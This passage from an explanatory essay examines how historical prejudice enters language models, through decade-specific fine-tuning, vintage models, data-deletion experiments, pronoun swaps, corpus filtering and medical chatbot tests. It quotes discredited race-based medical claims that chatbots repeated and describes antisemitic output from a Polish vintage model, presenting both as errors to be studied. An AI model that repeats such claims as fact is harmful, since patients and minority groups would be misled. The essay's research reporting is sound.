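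To check that the fine-tuning had worked, the researchers asked the models for scenes from the 1950s and measured what share of the names and places also occur in the novels of that decade. For Llama, the share rose from 0.4 to 23.4 percent. They then tested for bias with sentence openings that mention a role but no group, such as "The CEO of the company I am interviewing for is". They collected 50 completions of each opening from each version and used OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort them by the group they described. The table shows Llama's results for four openings, as percentages of the 50 completions.

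| Decade of the novels | Chief executive is a woman | Chief executive is a man | Woman has a same-sex partner | Mathematician is Black | Mathematician is white | Person defacing a monument is linked to Islam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950s | 8 | 60 | 2 | 28 | 20 | 22 |
| 1960s | 4 | 50 | 0 | 26 | 20 | 34 |
| 1970s | 8 | 62 | 0 | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| 1980s | 4 | 62 | 0 | 22 | 12 | 36 |
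| 1990s | 12 | 36 | 6 | 28 | 20 | 26 |
| 2000s | 12 | 36 | 10 | 14 | 18 | 38 |
| 2010s | 22 | 42 | 12 | 6 | 10 | 48 |

These percentages are based on small numbers of completions. The rise in women chief executives from 8 to 22 percent is a change from 4 completions to 11, which chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that the rise in negative portrayals of Islam, from 26 percent in the 1990s version to 38 percent in the 2000s version, reflects attitudes after the attacks of September 2001. That is a change from 13 completions to 19, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The 1980s version had also already reached 36 percent.

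The rise over the whole period, from 22 to 48 percent, is much harder to attribute to chance. It also fits Garg and colleagues' analysis of 1.8 million *New York Times* articles published between 1988 and 2005. Words for Islam were more closely associated with words for terrorism than words for Christianity were, and the association grew after the World Trade Center bombing of 1993 and again after September 2001.

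The share of Black mathematicians fell from 28 to 6 percent, which Madhusudan and colleagues take as a sign of how rarely recent fiction portrays Black scientists. But the share of white mathematicians also fell, from 20 to 10 percent, so at least part of the change must be that the later versions mentioned race less often.

The paper's main argument that these patterns came from the novels, and were not already in the models, is that three models with different designs and earlier training ended up alike. On average, between 69 and 73 percent of their completions about a nurse described a woman, and between 47 and 53 percent of those about a chief executive described a man. Fine-tuning moved the models in different directions on other subjects, making Llama mention Christianity and Islam less often and Gemini mention them more often.

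The agreement about nurses and chief executives is weak evidence, because modern models might well give similar answers without being trained on any novels. The three models also disagreed about the top student in a physics class, who was a woman in 47 percent of Gemini's completions and 15 percent of Mixtral's. The study's design supports a better argument, because all seven versions of Llama started from the same model and went through the same procedure. Any systematic difference between them therefore has to come from the novels.

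That argument would fail if the original models had been trained on a larger share of the novels from some decades than from others, and they may have been. Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books that developers have used for pretraining, contains 59 percent of the 1950s novels and 92 percent of those from the 2000s. Madhusudan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Gemini separately on novels inside and outside Books3. They found no significant difference in how well it reproduced names and places, which suggests that fine-tuning had a similar effect whether or not the novels were in the original training data. They did not report the same comparison for prejudice.

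A fine-tuned model also keeps much of what it learned before fine-tuning. The role of CEO does not appear in the 1950s novels, so the model fine-tuned on them had to combine the novels' general portrayal of men and women with a concept it had learned from modern text. Madhusudan and colleagues count this as an advantage over embeddings, which have no vector for a missing word. But it is a serious drawback for a historian who wants to know how 1950s novels portrayed company bosses.

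The novels are also a narrow sample, since all are bestselling fiction and most of their authors were white, male and Christian. GPT-4 added some error when sorting the completions, as it classified 46 of 50 correctly in a test. The study gives reasonable evidence that novels from different decades lead the same model to produce different portrayals, but its individual percentages are too imprecise to show when attitudes changed.

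### Models with no modern text

Researchers can keep modern text out by training a model from scratch on old text alone. Owain Evans, an AI researcher, coined the term "vintage" language models for models trained this way. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented talkie-1930 in the post *Introducing talkie* and described it as the largest vintage model they knew of. The table lists it with three others.

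| Model | Training text | Parameters | Tokens of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie-1930 | English from before 1931 | 13 billion | 260 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Historical text, with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English from 1700 to 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion |
| Wieszcz-XIX (largest version) | Polish from 1800 to 1918 | 349 million | 6.7 billion |

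Levine and colleagues built a "modern twin" of talkie with the same architecture and amount of computation, but trained it on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Measuring both models' prejudices would come close to isolating the effect of the text, but the published comparison covers only ability. The twins performed similarly on basic language and numeracy, while talkie did worse on knowledge. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. On prejudice, the post warns only that talkie reflects the culture and values of its texts and can produce offensive output. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a measured comparison of the twins' prejudices.

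Even that comparison would not completely isolate the effect of the date. Software transcribed the old books and newspapers from scans and made many mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised the figure to 70 percent. A vintage model could therefore score differently on a test of stereotypes partly because it writes less coherently.

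Another possible comparison is among the Ranke-4B models, which a team of economic historians trained with different cutoff dates, according to *A Language Model from 1913*. Giving each model the same test could show how a prejudice changes as text from later years is added. The later models were presumably still trained on most of the older text, so the test would measure the effect of adding the new years rather than the prejudice in each year's text alone.

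*A Language Model from 1913* measures the historical knowledge and language ability of TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, but not its prejudices. The paper describes the model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview", drawn mainly from American and British publications.

The cutoff dates also don't exclude all later text. Talkie has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced information about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced this to journals and other serials, which the library catalogue may date by the year they began, so later volumes of a series that started before 1913 could pass the filter.

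Such leaks are rare when researchers ask about facts. *A Language Model from 1913* asked several vintage models, including talkie, more than 1,000 questions each about events after the cutoff, and every model answered less than 1 percent correctly. Later social values could also leak in, and the paper notes that these are harder to detect because someone has to draw out particular answers and judge them. A vintage model that seems unusually tolerant for 1913 might have learned that tolerance from a volume printed in 1964.

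Turning a vintage model into a chatbot can also introduce modern values. Levine and colleagues wrote talkie's first chatbot training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used a present-day model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to grade its answers. They accept that this inevitably made its behaviour less true to its period. TypewriterLM's chatbot training was stricter, using only example answers whose words came from the pre-1913 source passage or from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". With either method, a test of what models learn from old text should use the model as it was before chatbot training.

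Warnings about inherited prejudice are common in this field. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a model of classical Chinese, states that the model reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy, including views that are offensive today. A warning like this doesn't indicate how often users should expect such views.

In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) tried to count these prejudices. The corpus contains 3.1 billion words of Polish, mostly from newspapers and other periodicals, and almost four fifths of it comes from the Jagiellonian Digital Library. The models contain little information about anything later than their sources. When Kocur asked the largest one when the Berlin Wall fell, it answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince.

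Kocur tested for prejudice using the approach of Sheng and colleagues, but with neutral prompts instead of prompts that each named a group. The neutral prompts came from documents that the model had not trained on and that named no national, ethnic or religious group. The largest model produced 2,577 continuations, and a word list flagged 320 of them (12.42 percent) as naming such a group. Kocur read 32 of the 320, in random order, and judged 3 to be prejudiced.

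Three out of 32 is about 9 percent, but with so few texts read, the true share among the flagged texts could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 24 percent. Prejudiced remarks about such groups would then appear in roughly 0.4 to 3 percent of all the continuations, provided the word list missed none. The word list did not cover women, so the test did not look for prejudice against them.

Automated judging did not narrow the range. Kocur gave five present-day language models the same written definition of prejudice and had them score 301 continuations that an earlier version of the word list had flagged. The most lenient judge classified 6.3 percent of them as prejudiced and the strictest 39.9 percent. Only 27 of these texts also had a human rating, too few to show which judge was most accurate. This disagreement is a problem for measuring vintage models on a large scale, because reading by hand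 is slow and the results of automated judging depend heavily on the choice of judge.

Prejudice was easy to find when the prompt was about Jews. Kocur gave two of the models the heading "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase from the period. The 107-million-parameter model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who promotes drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model wrote in the style of a population report and invented the figures. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province, then a few lines later gave the total number of Jews there as 82,000. These are single samples, and Kocur presents them only as evidence that a prompt can bring out such writing. He argues against suppressing it in a model meant for historians.

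Kocur compared two modern Polish models with the vintage models on vocabulary and spelling, but didn't give any modern Polish model the same test for prejudice. The results show that a model trained only on old text can reproduce the antisemitism of its time, but not whether it is more prejudiced than a model trained on modern text, or by how much.

### Deleting newspaper articles

A direct way to find out whether particular texts cause an association is to remove them and train again. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this with 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 and with about 29,000 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia. They defined an article's contribution to bias as:

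contribution = B(whole corpus) − B(corpus without the article)

The WEAT effect size (B) for the association of science with male words and the arts with female words was 1.14 in the *New York Times* embeddings and 0.96 in the Wikipedia embeddings.

Retraining the embedding 1.4 million times, leaving out a different article each time, would take far too long, so Brunet and colleagues estimated the effect of each deletion instead. They used GloVe, which is trained on a table of co-occurrence counts that is the sum of smaller tables, one for each article. Deleting an article means subtracting its counts. The researchers derived a formula that estimates how far each vector in the test would move after the subtraction. To simplify the calculation, the formula treats the context vectors and other parameters as fixed, so each word's movement can be worked out separately. They then recalculated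 the effect size from the moved vectors.

To test the estimates, Brunet and colleagues deleted sets of articles and trained five new embeddings on what was left. They trained five because random starting values alone make the effect size vary from run to run. The predicted effect sizes correlated almost perfectly with the measured ones (r² of at least 0.985). The table gives the measured changes for Wikipedia.

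| Articles deleted | Change after deleting those that most increased the bias | Change after deleting those that most reduced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the association reversed, with science closer to the female words. Deleting 1,000 articles, or 0.07 percent of the total, was enough to reverse it in the *New York Times* corpus. The choice of articles mattered far more than the number. Only 2 of 36 random sets, across both corpora and two association tests, changed the result significantly, compared with 38 of 40 targeted sets.

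Removing articles that biased one type of word embedding also reduced bias in another. Brunet and colleagues identified the 10,000 *New York Times* articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe embeddings, less than 1 percent of the corpus, and trained word2vec embeddings without them. The effect size of the bias fell from 1.35 to 0.11. These embeddings solved word analogies about as well as those trained on the full corpus, so the deletions had not simply damaged them.

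Most of the articles that increased the bias were ordinary reports about men in science. The one with the largest estimated contribution was an obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory. Another listed 60 new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all of them men. These texts are more like the census figures on women lawyers than Justice Bradley's opinion, because they accurately record who held a position. A filter for sexist language would be unlikely to remove them.

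"For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", an article about unequal pay and recognition, was among those that most reduced the bias. Although its subject is exclusion, it puts women and astronomy in the same sentences. Harald Korneliussen describes the opposite effect, in which a rant against a stereotype may strengthen it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related words. They affected the result through shared neighbouring words, so counting how often the test words appear together would have missed them. When the researchers chose ten Wikipedia articles by such a count, deleting them reduced the bias by only 4 percent instead of 40.

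Reversing the score by removing 0.07 percent of the articles is less dramatic than it sounds, because the test used only eight words for each category, and rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers" moved much further than common ones when articles were removed. That is why many of the influential articles were about astronomy. A few well-chosen deletions can therefore change the score substantially without changing most of what the corpus conveys about women and science. Brunet and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in WEAT. They also found a clear shift in the expected direction with a different measure, which places each science and arts word on a line between male and female terms, but that measure used the same word lists.

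Despite this, the experiment supports a causal claim that the comparisons between decades cannot, because removing particular texts changed the association while the rest of the corpus and the method stayed the same. However, the experiment tested embeddings, not a model that writes sentences.

### Swapping pronouns in a language model

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) carried out a similar intervention on language models in *Pythia*. Pythia is a family of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, trained on public text in a recorded order. The developers saved 154 copies of each model at different points in its training, so a researcher can start from one of these copies and repeat the rest of the training with a single change to the text.

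Biderman and colleagues restarted training from the point where 21 billion tokens, or 7 percent of the training, remained. They used the same passages but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for models of 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also ran a version that covered the last 21 percent.

Two tests compared the altered models with the originals. WinoBias uses sentences in which a pronoun refers to someone with a particular occupation, and the score in this comparison was how often the model gave the stereotyped pronoun a higher probability than the alternative. CrowS-Pairs pairs a stereotyping sentence with a less stereotyped version and counts how often the model gives a higher probability to the stereotyping one.

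The swap reduced the preference for stereotyped pronouns on WinoBias at every model size, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model switched to favouring the non-stereotyped pronoun. Gender bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the correlations in their corpus more thoroughly, including stereotypes. Performance on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, changed only slightly.

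This is the best-controlled evidence that the proportions of words in pretraining text affect a language model's stereotypes, because the models' training text differed only in its pronouns. Two different corpora would also have differed in subject matter, quality of writing and the order of passages.

It is less clear what the altered models learned. The swap tilted the text heavily towards women instead of balancing it, and each change from "he" to "she" also changed the pronoun used near any occupations mentioned. A model might lose its preference for "he" after "engineer" because it has unlearned a link between engineering and men, or because it now expects "she" almost everywhere. A single average score can't distinguish these explanations. CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and Biderman and colleagues leave open whether the models' bias was changing or the test was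 unreliable.

The experiment also covered only gender, and changing pronouns is much simpler than the differences between a newspaper from 1913 and a web page today. Still, the altered text was a small part of what each model processed. The 6.9-billion-parameter model saw ordinary pronouns for the first 93 percent of its training, and the altered text in the last 7 percent was enough to reverse its preference.

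## How does the prejudice of earlier decades reach a present-day model?

Most of the text in a present-day corpus comes from the web, and people wrote nearly all of it long after courts and employers dropped the rules that kept women out of the legal profession. A model trained on this corpus can still acquire older prejudices. Some developers add old books and newspapers to the corpus. Recent text also passes on older injustice when it keeps outdated categories, repeats discredited claims, reports inequalities that past laws helped create, or quotes prejudiced statements to condemn them. Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these contributes, and a model can learn a single association in several of these ways at once.

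### Old books and newspapers

The share of old text varies greatly between corpora. In Common Corpus, digitised books and periodicals, most of them at least 80 years old, supply 886 billion of the roughly two trillion tokens, or 44 percent. The American newspapers among them date from 1690 to 1963, a period that covers slavery and nearly all of legal segregation. Little of this material is in ordinary web collections. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2 percent of the pages from the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb overlapped with Common Corpus.

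Copyright law is one reason why open corpora contain so much old text. Levendowski (2018), in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*, argued that the law pushes developers towards "biased, low-friction data", meaning data that is demonstrably biased but easy to obtain and legally safe. The article's main example is fairly recent. In 2003 an American regulator published 1.6 million emails by employees of Enron, a Texas energy company that had collapsed amid a fraud investigation. Researchers trained many systems on these emails because there were few other large collections of real email and the employees were unlikely to sue.

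Anyone may copy works in the public domain without copyright risk. In 2018, most of those in the United States dated from before 1923, when the authors in the literary canon were "wealthier, whiter, and more Western" than today. A corpus limited to works from before 1923 would contain the prejudice of its time but none of the later writing that challenged it. Levendowski gives the example of the word "queer", which the Marquess of Queensberry used as a slur for gay men in 1894 and which many gay people later reclaimed. The reclaimed meaning and the acronym "LGBTQ" would both be missing from such a corpus, so a system trained only on it could not give a useful answer to a teenager who asks whether she might be queer.

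Modern freely licensed text also has gaps. In a 2011 survey, only 8.5 percent of Wikipedia's editors were women, although other researchers put the figure closer to 16 percent. When Levendowski was writing, the English Wikipedia had an article of nearly 4,000 words on the American football player Rob Gronkowski and none on Stanleyetta Titus, a suffragist and one of New York's first women lawyers.

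Levendowski's remedy was fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission and would let developers train on newer and more varied works. In *bias mitigation using the copyright doctrine of fair use* (2017), a response to an earlier version of Levendowski's article, Fast Forward Labs accepted the legal analysis but called the benefits overstated. It saw no reason to believe that recent textbooks would be less biased than Wikipedia.

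The copyright argument for using old text now applies mainly to developers who want to publish their training data. Developers of closed models have trained on copyrighted material anyway, often relying on fair use as a defence. Open projects' incentive to use old text has, if anything, grown. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restrict the use of 45 percent of C4, a popular collection of web text. The copyright cutoff has also moved forward, and American works from before 1931 are now free to use. According to *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the supply of text for training historical models peaks in the century before 1930, because of how publishing developed and when copyright expires.

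### Filtering historical text

*Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 collections from Common Corpus, in nine languages, to find out how much offensive material this old text contains. Filters designed for the web did not work well on them. One classifier gave higher toxicity scores to passages that had many capital letters or contained words such as "fear" and "army". Lists of forbidden words also caused mistakes. In one collection of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

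Arnett and colleagues therefore wrote their own scale, which scores a text from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A text scores 0 if it mentions a stereotype objectively, 1 if it implies a biased belief, and 2 if it clearly expresses one without aggression. It scores 3 if it promotes hatred or the superiority of one group, or if it argues persuasively for a stereotype.

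Meta's Llama 3.1 scored two million samples on this scale. Violence was the most common problem. In each of the other categories, generally less than 5 percent of texts scored above 0. No more than 3 percent of texts received the highest score in any category or collection.

These rates are lower than a reader of nineteenth-century newspapers might expect, and they probably understate how much prejudice a model could learn from the collections. The researchers deliberately set a high bar for the top score, and they had only 15 human-rated passages to check Llama's judgement against. The scale also measures only the attitudes a text expresses, so a page of court reports in which every lawyer is a man would score 0, even though it teaches a model to link lawyers with men. And even 1 percent of a collection of 886 billion tokens is nearly 9 billion tokens.

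Running Llama on the whole corpus would have been too slow, so Arnett and colleagues used about 640,000 of the scored samples to train a much smaller classifier, Celadon. It processes 100,000 samples in 5 minutes, compared with 205 minutes for Llama. Its accuracy, weighted to account for rare scores, is between 70 and 75 percent depending on the category. The total score across the five categories determines what happens to a text.

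| Total score | Treatment |
| --- | --- |
| 0 to 3, with no 3 in any single category | The text stays as it is |
| 4 to 6, or a single 3 with 0 everywhere else | Llama adds a content warning |
| 7 or more | Llama rewrites the text |

Each category can contribute at most 3 points, so a text has to score in at least three categories to reach 7. A tract that calls for violence against a racial group could score 3 for race and 3 for violence and still only get a warning. Justice Bradley's opinion on women's "timidity" would probably score 2 or 3 for gender and little else, so the pipeline would either leave it alone or attach a warning. The researchers chose lenient thresholds because they wanted to preserve the historical character of the documents and had too little public-domain text to throw much away.

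The warnings give cultural, ethical, legal or moral reasons why a passage may be harmful, in the hope that a model will learn to reason about such content. Llama has instructions to remove the prejudice from the texts it rewrites but keep their original style. If a text contains only prejudice, Llama tends to produce one that argues the opposite. Nobody in the period wrote these documents, and a model trained on many of them would learn from a record that makes the past look more tolerant than it was.

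Celadon is now part of the cleaning process for Common Corpus. Langlais and colleagues trained two models on the corpus, with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and tested them on grammar, story endings and cause and effect. The models performed about as well as others of their size. The tests did not cover prejudice, so it is still unknown whether the warnings and rewriting reduce the prejudice a model inherits.

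### The categories of a newspaper archive

Archives also preserve the labels that people once used to sort documents. *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI* (Bhargava, Jespersen and colleagues, 2025) examines a program that assigns topic tags to news stories. The program was trained on *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, which the newspaper's staff had tagged by subject. One of its 600 tags was "blacks", a term that Bhargava and colleagues call antiquated and othering. The staff had put it on 22,332 articles, 1.2 percent of the archive.

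The researchers used a method called LIME to find out what the program had learned to associate with the tag. LIME creates many slightly altered versions of each article, in this case 1,000, and uses the results to estimate which words raise or lower the score. "Racial" and "racism" raised the score for "blacks", and so did "Hispanic", "minorities" and "women". The tag seemed to work partly as a detector of stories about racism.

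It did not do that job consistently either. The researchers gave the program two stories about discrimination against Asian Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic. A Fox News story scored 0.35 for "blacks", above the 0.2 threshold for showing the tag, mainly because it contained the word "racism". A CNN story scored 0.04, and the program classified it as health coverage. The program had no suitable tag for either story, because the newspaper's staff had used tags about Asians too rarely for any to be among the 600.

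The program gave three of four stories about the Black Lives Matter movement scores between 0.65 and 0.77. It gave the fourth 0.02 because that story mostly used the abbreviation "BLM". *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools* (Savage, 2025) reports that the program entirely missed stories that used only the abbreviation, but the researchers describe just this one. The miss is not good evidence of prejudice, since a program trained on articles up to 2007 would fail to recognise any abbreviation that came into use later.

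Bhargava and colleagues also ran the program on 437 articles that Black news outlets published in April 2023. Among stories that passed the threshold, those from Black outlets scored lower than those from the *New York Times* or other national media. The highest-scoring stories in the national media were largely about police, juries and lawsuits, as were those that the *Times* had tagged "blacks". The Black outlets' highest-scoring stories had less about policing and more about individuals. The program had learned how one national newspaper wrote about Black Americans, which matched poorly with how Black journalists write for Black readers. However, the researchers read only 25 stories from each source and based the word analysis on 20.

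This program learned from labels, which a language model in pretraining does not have. The newspaper's staff had chosen "blacks" as a topic and tagged articles with it, and the program learned to reproduce those tags. Use of the word "blacks" in an article correlated at 0.82 with the tag, so a model trained on the articles alone would still encounter much the same grouping. The program also relied partly on unlabelled text, because it represented words with word2vec embeddings made from Google News. Bhargava and colleagues suggest that the connection between Black Americans, Hispanic people and women may come from both the labelled articles and the embeddings.

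The labels did make the problem easier to find. Someone using the program could see "blacks" in its output, wonder what it meant and calculate a score for any story. A language model trained on the same archive might group the same people and subjects together without having a name for the group, and a researcher would have to suspect the pattern before testing for it. A language model does have the advantage of not being confined to a fixed list of tags. If its corpus includes newer articles, it can learn that "BLM" and "Black Lives Matter" mean the same thing.

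### Race-based medicine

Recent text can keep an old claim in circulation, especially if professionals believed it until recently. *Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) tested four chatbots: ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. Four physicians wrote nine questions about race and the body. Some concerned formulas that doctors had used until recently. Others came from a 2016 study in which American medical students and junior doctors held false beliefs about Black patients. Each chatbot answered each question five times, and two physicians checked all 180 answers for discredited claims about race.

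| Subject | Results |
| --- | --- |
| Kidney function | ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes recommended adjusting for race, even when the question didn't mention it |
| Lung capacity | Chatbots gave race-based answers if the question was about a Black patient, but not if it left race out |
| Skin thickness | All four described differences between Black and white skin that do not exist |
| Pain threshold | GPT-4 was right all five times, while Claude sometimes claimed a biological difference |
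| Brain size | All four correctly denied any difference |

The kidney question shows how such a claim can affect people who never mention race. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and older formulas gave Black patients a higher estimate from the same test result, which can make kidney disease look milder than it is. ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes defended this adjustment with a false generalisation about Black people's muscle mass.

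Omiye and colleagues suggest that the chatbots learned these claims in pretraining, from internet text and textbooks that nobody had checked for outdated research. Human ratings in post-training may then have corrected the most notorious ones, such as the claim about brain size. The researchers could not confirm this because the companies did not disclose how they trained the models.

The dates make the first part of the explanation plausible. The National Kidney Foundation announced the removal of race from estimates of kidney function in 2021, and the American Thoracic Society issued its statement on race in lung tests in 2023, the year of the experiment. Reputable medical texts from the 2010s would have presented the adjustments as normal practice. This supports Fast Forward Labs' objection to Levendowski, because replacing old books with recent textbooks would not have kept these formulas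 out of the training data.

The models tested are now several generations old, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have published a repeat of the nine questions on current ones. The follow-up studies examined different questions. In *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology* (2024), none of the three chatbots gave Black and Hispanic patients too large a share of cancer cases, but ChatGPT and Gemini linked these patients to substance abuse more often than they did white or Asian patients.

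Newer papers, such as *Same child, different risk*, a 2026 study of childhood obesity, still cite the 2023 experiment as evidence about commercial models. *Assessing the Current Limitations of Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, states in the present tense that models often recommend inconsistent treatment based on false ideas about racial biology. Without a retest, no one can know how far that still holds for these questions. A model trained on such reviews may learn an outdated description of chatbots.

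### Accurate reports of unequal conditions

Text can also carry the effects of old laws without containing a false or prejudiced sentence. American states once required Black and white children to attend separate schools, and property deeds barred Black families from many neighbourhoods. A report on house prices or exam results in those neighbourhoods today can be correct in every figure and never mention the deeds. It would score 0 in all five categories of Arnett and colleagues' scale, and it would remain in the corpus after old documents were removed.

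The best-documented example is employment. The embedding that Caliskan and colleagues tested matched women's share of occupations in 2015, decades after American law had banned most sex discrimination in hiring. In Brunet and colleagues' experiment, many of the articles that linked science with men were ordinary news reports and obituaries. Obituaries reflect especially old hiring practices. One published this year for an 80-year-old astronomer describes someone who entered the profession half a century ago.

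Something similar may happen with medical care. In *Unmasking and quantifying racial bias of large language models*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 real patient cases and asked them to predict costs, time in hospital and survival. The models tended to predict higher costs and longer stays for white patients, and much better chances of survival in difficult cases. Yang and colleagues point out that this mirrors real disparities in American health care.

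The real disparities have many causes, including the segregation of hospitals and doctors' behaviour today. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) cites evidence that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain in every setting. A match between the models' predictions and real disparities doesn't prove that the models learned them from accurate reports, because the false beliefs that Omiye and colleagues found could push predictions in the same direction. Researchers would have to change the training text and compare the results to separate the two explanations.

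An accurate prediction can still do harm. If white patients receive more expensive care than Black patients who are equally ill, a correct forecast of spending will be higher for the white patients. A hospital that used the forecast to decide who needs extra help would then give Black patients less of it.

### Prejudice quoted in order to condemn it

Historians, journalists and scientists often have to repeat a prejudice in order to criticise it. Omiye and colleagues' paper, for example, quotes GPT-4's statement that normal lung function is 10 to 15 percent lower in Black people, so that readers can see the error. The paper is free to read on PubMed Central, the U.S. National Institutes of Health's archive of medical papers, which is an established source of pretraining text. Training on the paper would push a model towards predicting "lower" at that point in the sentence, just as training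 on a textbook that endorsed the claim would.

The difference is that the surrounding text calls such claims debunked and racist. Some evidence suggests that language models learn this criticism together with the claim. When Omiye and colleagues asked whether white people have larger brains, some chatbots added that such ideas are racist and harmful. Post-training could also explain those answers, so they don't show what the models learned from the text alone.

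Criticism of injustice can also create associations its authors did not intend. Of the *New York Times* articles tagged "blacks", 17 percent were also tagged "discrimination". Much of that reporting presumably exposed unfair treatment, but it repeatedly placed Black Americans in stories about crime, poverty and victimhood. The tagging program then treated the word "racism" as a sign that a story was about Black Americans. The effect can also be helpful. In Brunet and colleagues' experiment, the article on women in astronomy weakened the link between science and men.

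Prejudiced text is difficult to filter out of training data. C4 excludes every page that contains any word from a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Such a rule deletes a history of a racial slur along with the abuse, and it can also remove writing by minorities. Arnett and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving objective mentions of a stereotype a score of 0 and telling their human raters to ignore slurs. They also added content warnings to old prejudiced text, so that criticism accompanies the prejudice. It is an open question whether a model trained on both learns more from the passage or from the warning.

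### How well modern models imitate the past

Old prejudice reaches modern models in many ways, but Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, found that models are not good at reproducing the outlook of an earlier period. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and asked it to continue them in the same style. They then used a separate model, trained to estimate when a text was written, to date both the genuine passages and the continuations. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for the genuine passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help.

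GPT-1914, a small model the team trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, matched the genuine dates closely. So did a smaller version of GPT-4o after fine-tuning on about 2,000 passages from the period. But the dating model probably relied on coarse features of style, so the researchers also tested whether human experts could tell the generated text from genuine writing.

The team chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. One was an encyclopedia entry on beriberi, which writers then often blamed on a fungus instead of a poor diet. Others were descriptions of places outside Europe, which tended to include racial generalisations. They wrote a question for each passage and collected answers from three models. Experts saw the three answers and the original passage, without labels, and had to pick the original.

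| Source | Times chosen as the original | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine text from 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned on the period | 45 | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |

Guessing at random would have given each source 25 percent. Against that baseline, the fine-tuned model fooled the experts fairly often, while the two ordinary models rarely did. Some of the ordinary models' answers were recognizable because they included remarks that a fact was not yet known in 1914. An earlier version of the test, in which experts judged whether single answers were plausible for the time, had produced only moderate agreement. One difficulty was deciding how ethnocentric an answer had to be to pass as one from 1914.

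Newer models are much better at the style. *Chronologic*, the 2026 follow-up, has 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. GPT-4o's answers sounded on average 79 years too modern, while GPT-6 Astra's were only 4 years off. When asked to write a passage that suited a particular author or publication, GPT-4o scored 26 and GPT-5.6, the best of the models, scored 71.7. Genuine text scores about 90.

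The same benchmark compares talkie-1930 with its twin trained on modern web text. Underwood and colleagues measured how often each model gave a genuine period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On fill-in-the-gap questions, talkie did so 39.5 percent of the time and the twin 18.2 percent. A model trained on the modern web therefore doesn't reliably favor the answers a writer from the period would give, even though its corpus contains some old text and a great deal about the past.

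These results are evidence against the idea that a modern model simply preserves the worldview of 1910, but they are weaker evidence that particular prejudices have not survived. The experiments tested whether models could deliberately imitate a period, and most did not measure prejudice. A model can fail at this imitation and still keep individual associations from the time. The chatbots in the medical experiment repeated old racial claims in modern clinical language, and other researchers have found stereotypes from the 1930s in modern models.

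According to Underwood and colleagues, the newest models still exaggerate how much old writing departs from present-day norms. When the models imitate nineteenth-century novels, characters say "thee" and "thou" where those in real novels would not, and women can become excessively pious. Someone who asks such a model what the Victorians thought of women may get a stereotype of the Victorians that is more likely to come from modern writing about the period than from Victorian writing.

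## Why does a representative corpus not remove the problem?

Collecting a more representative corpus may or may not keep a model from learning old prejudice, depending on what the corpus is supposed to represent. Chasalow and Levy found in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) that "representative" has never had a single settled meaning. When the statistician Anders Nicolai Kiaer proposed representative sampling in 1895, he wanted a sample to be an "approximate miniature" of the population. Other people use the word to mean "typical". For their 1929 study *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd looked for a town as representative as possible of American life. They deliberately picked one with few Black or foreign-born residents, then left its Black residents out of their results. Newspapers still treated the book as a portrait of the country.

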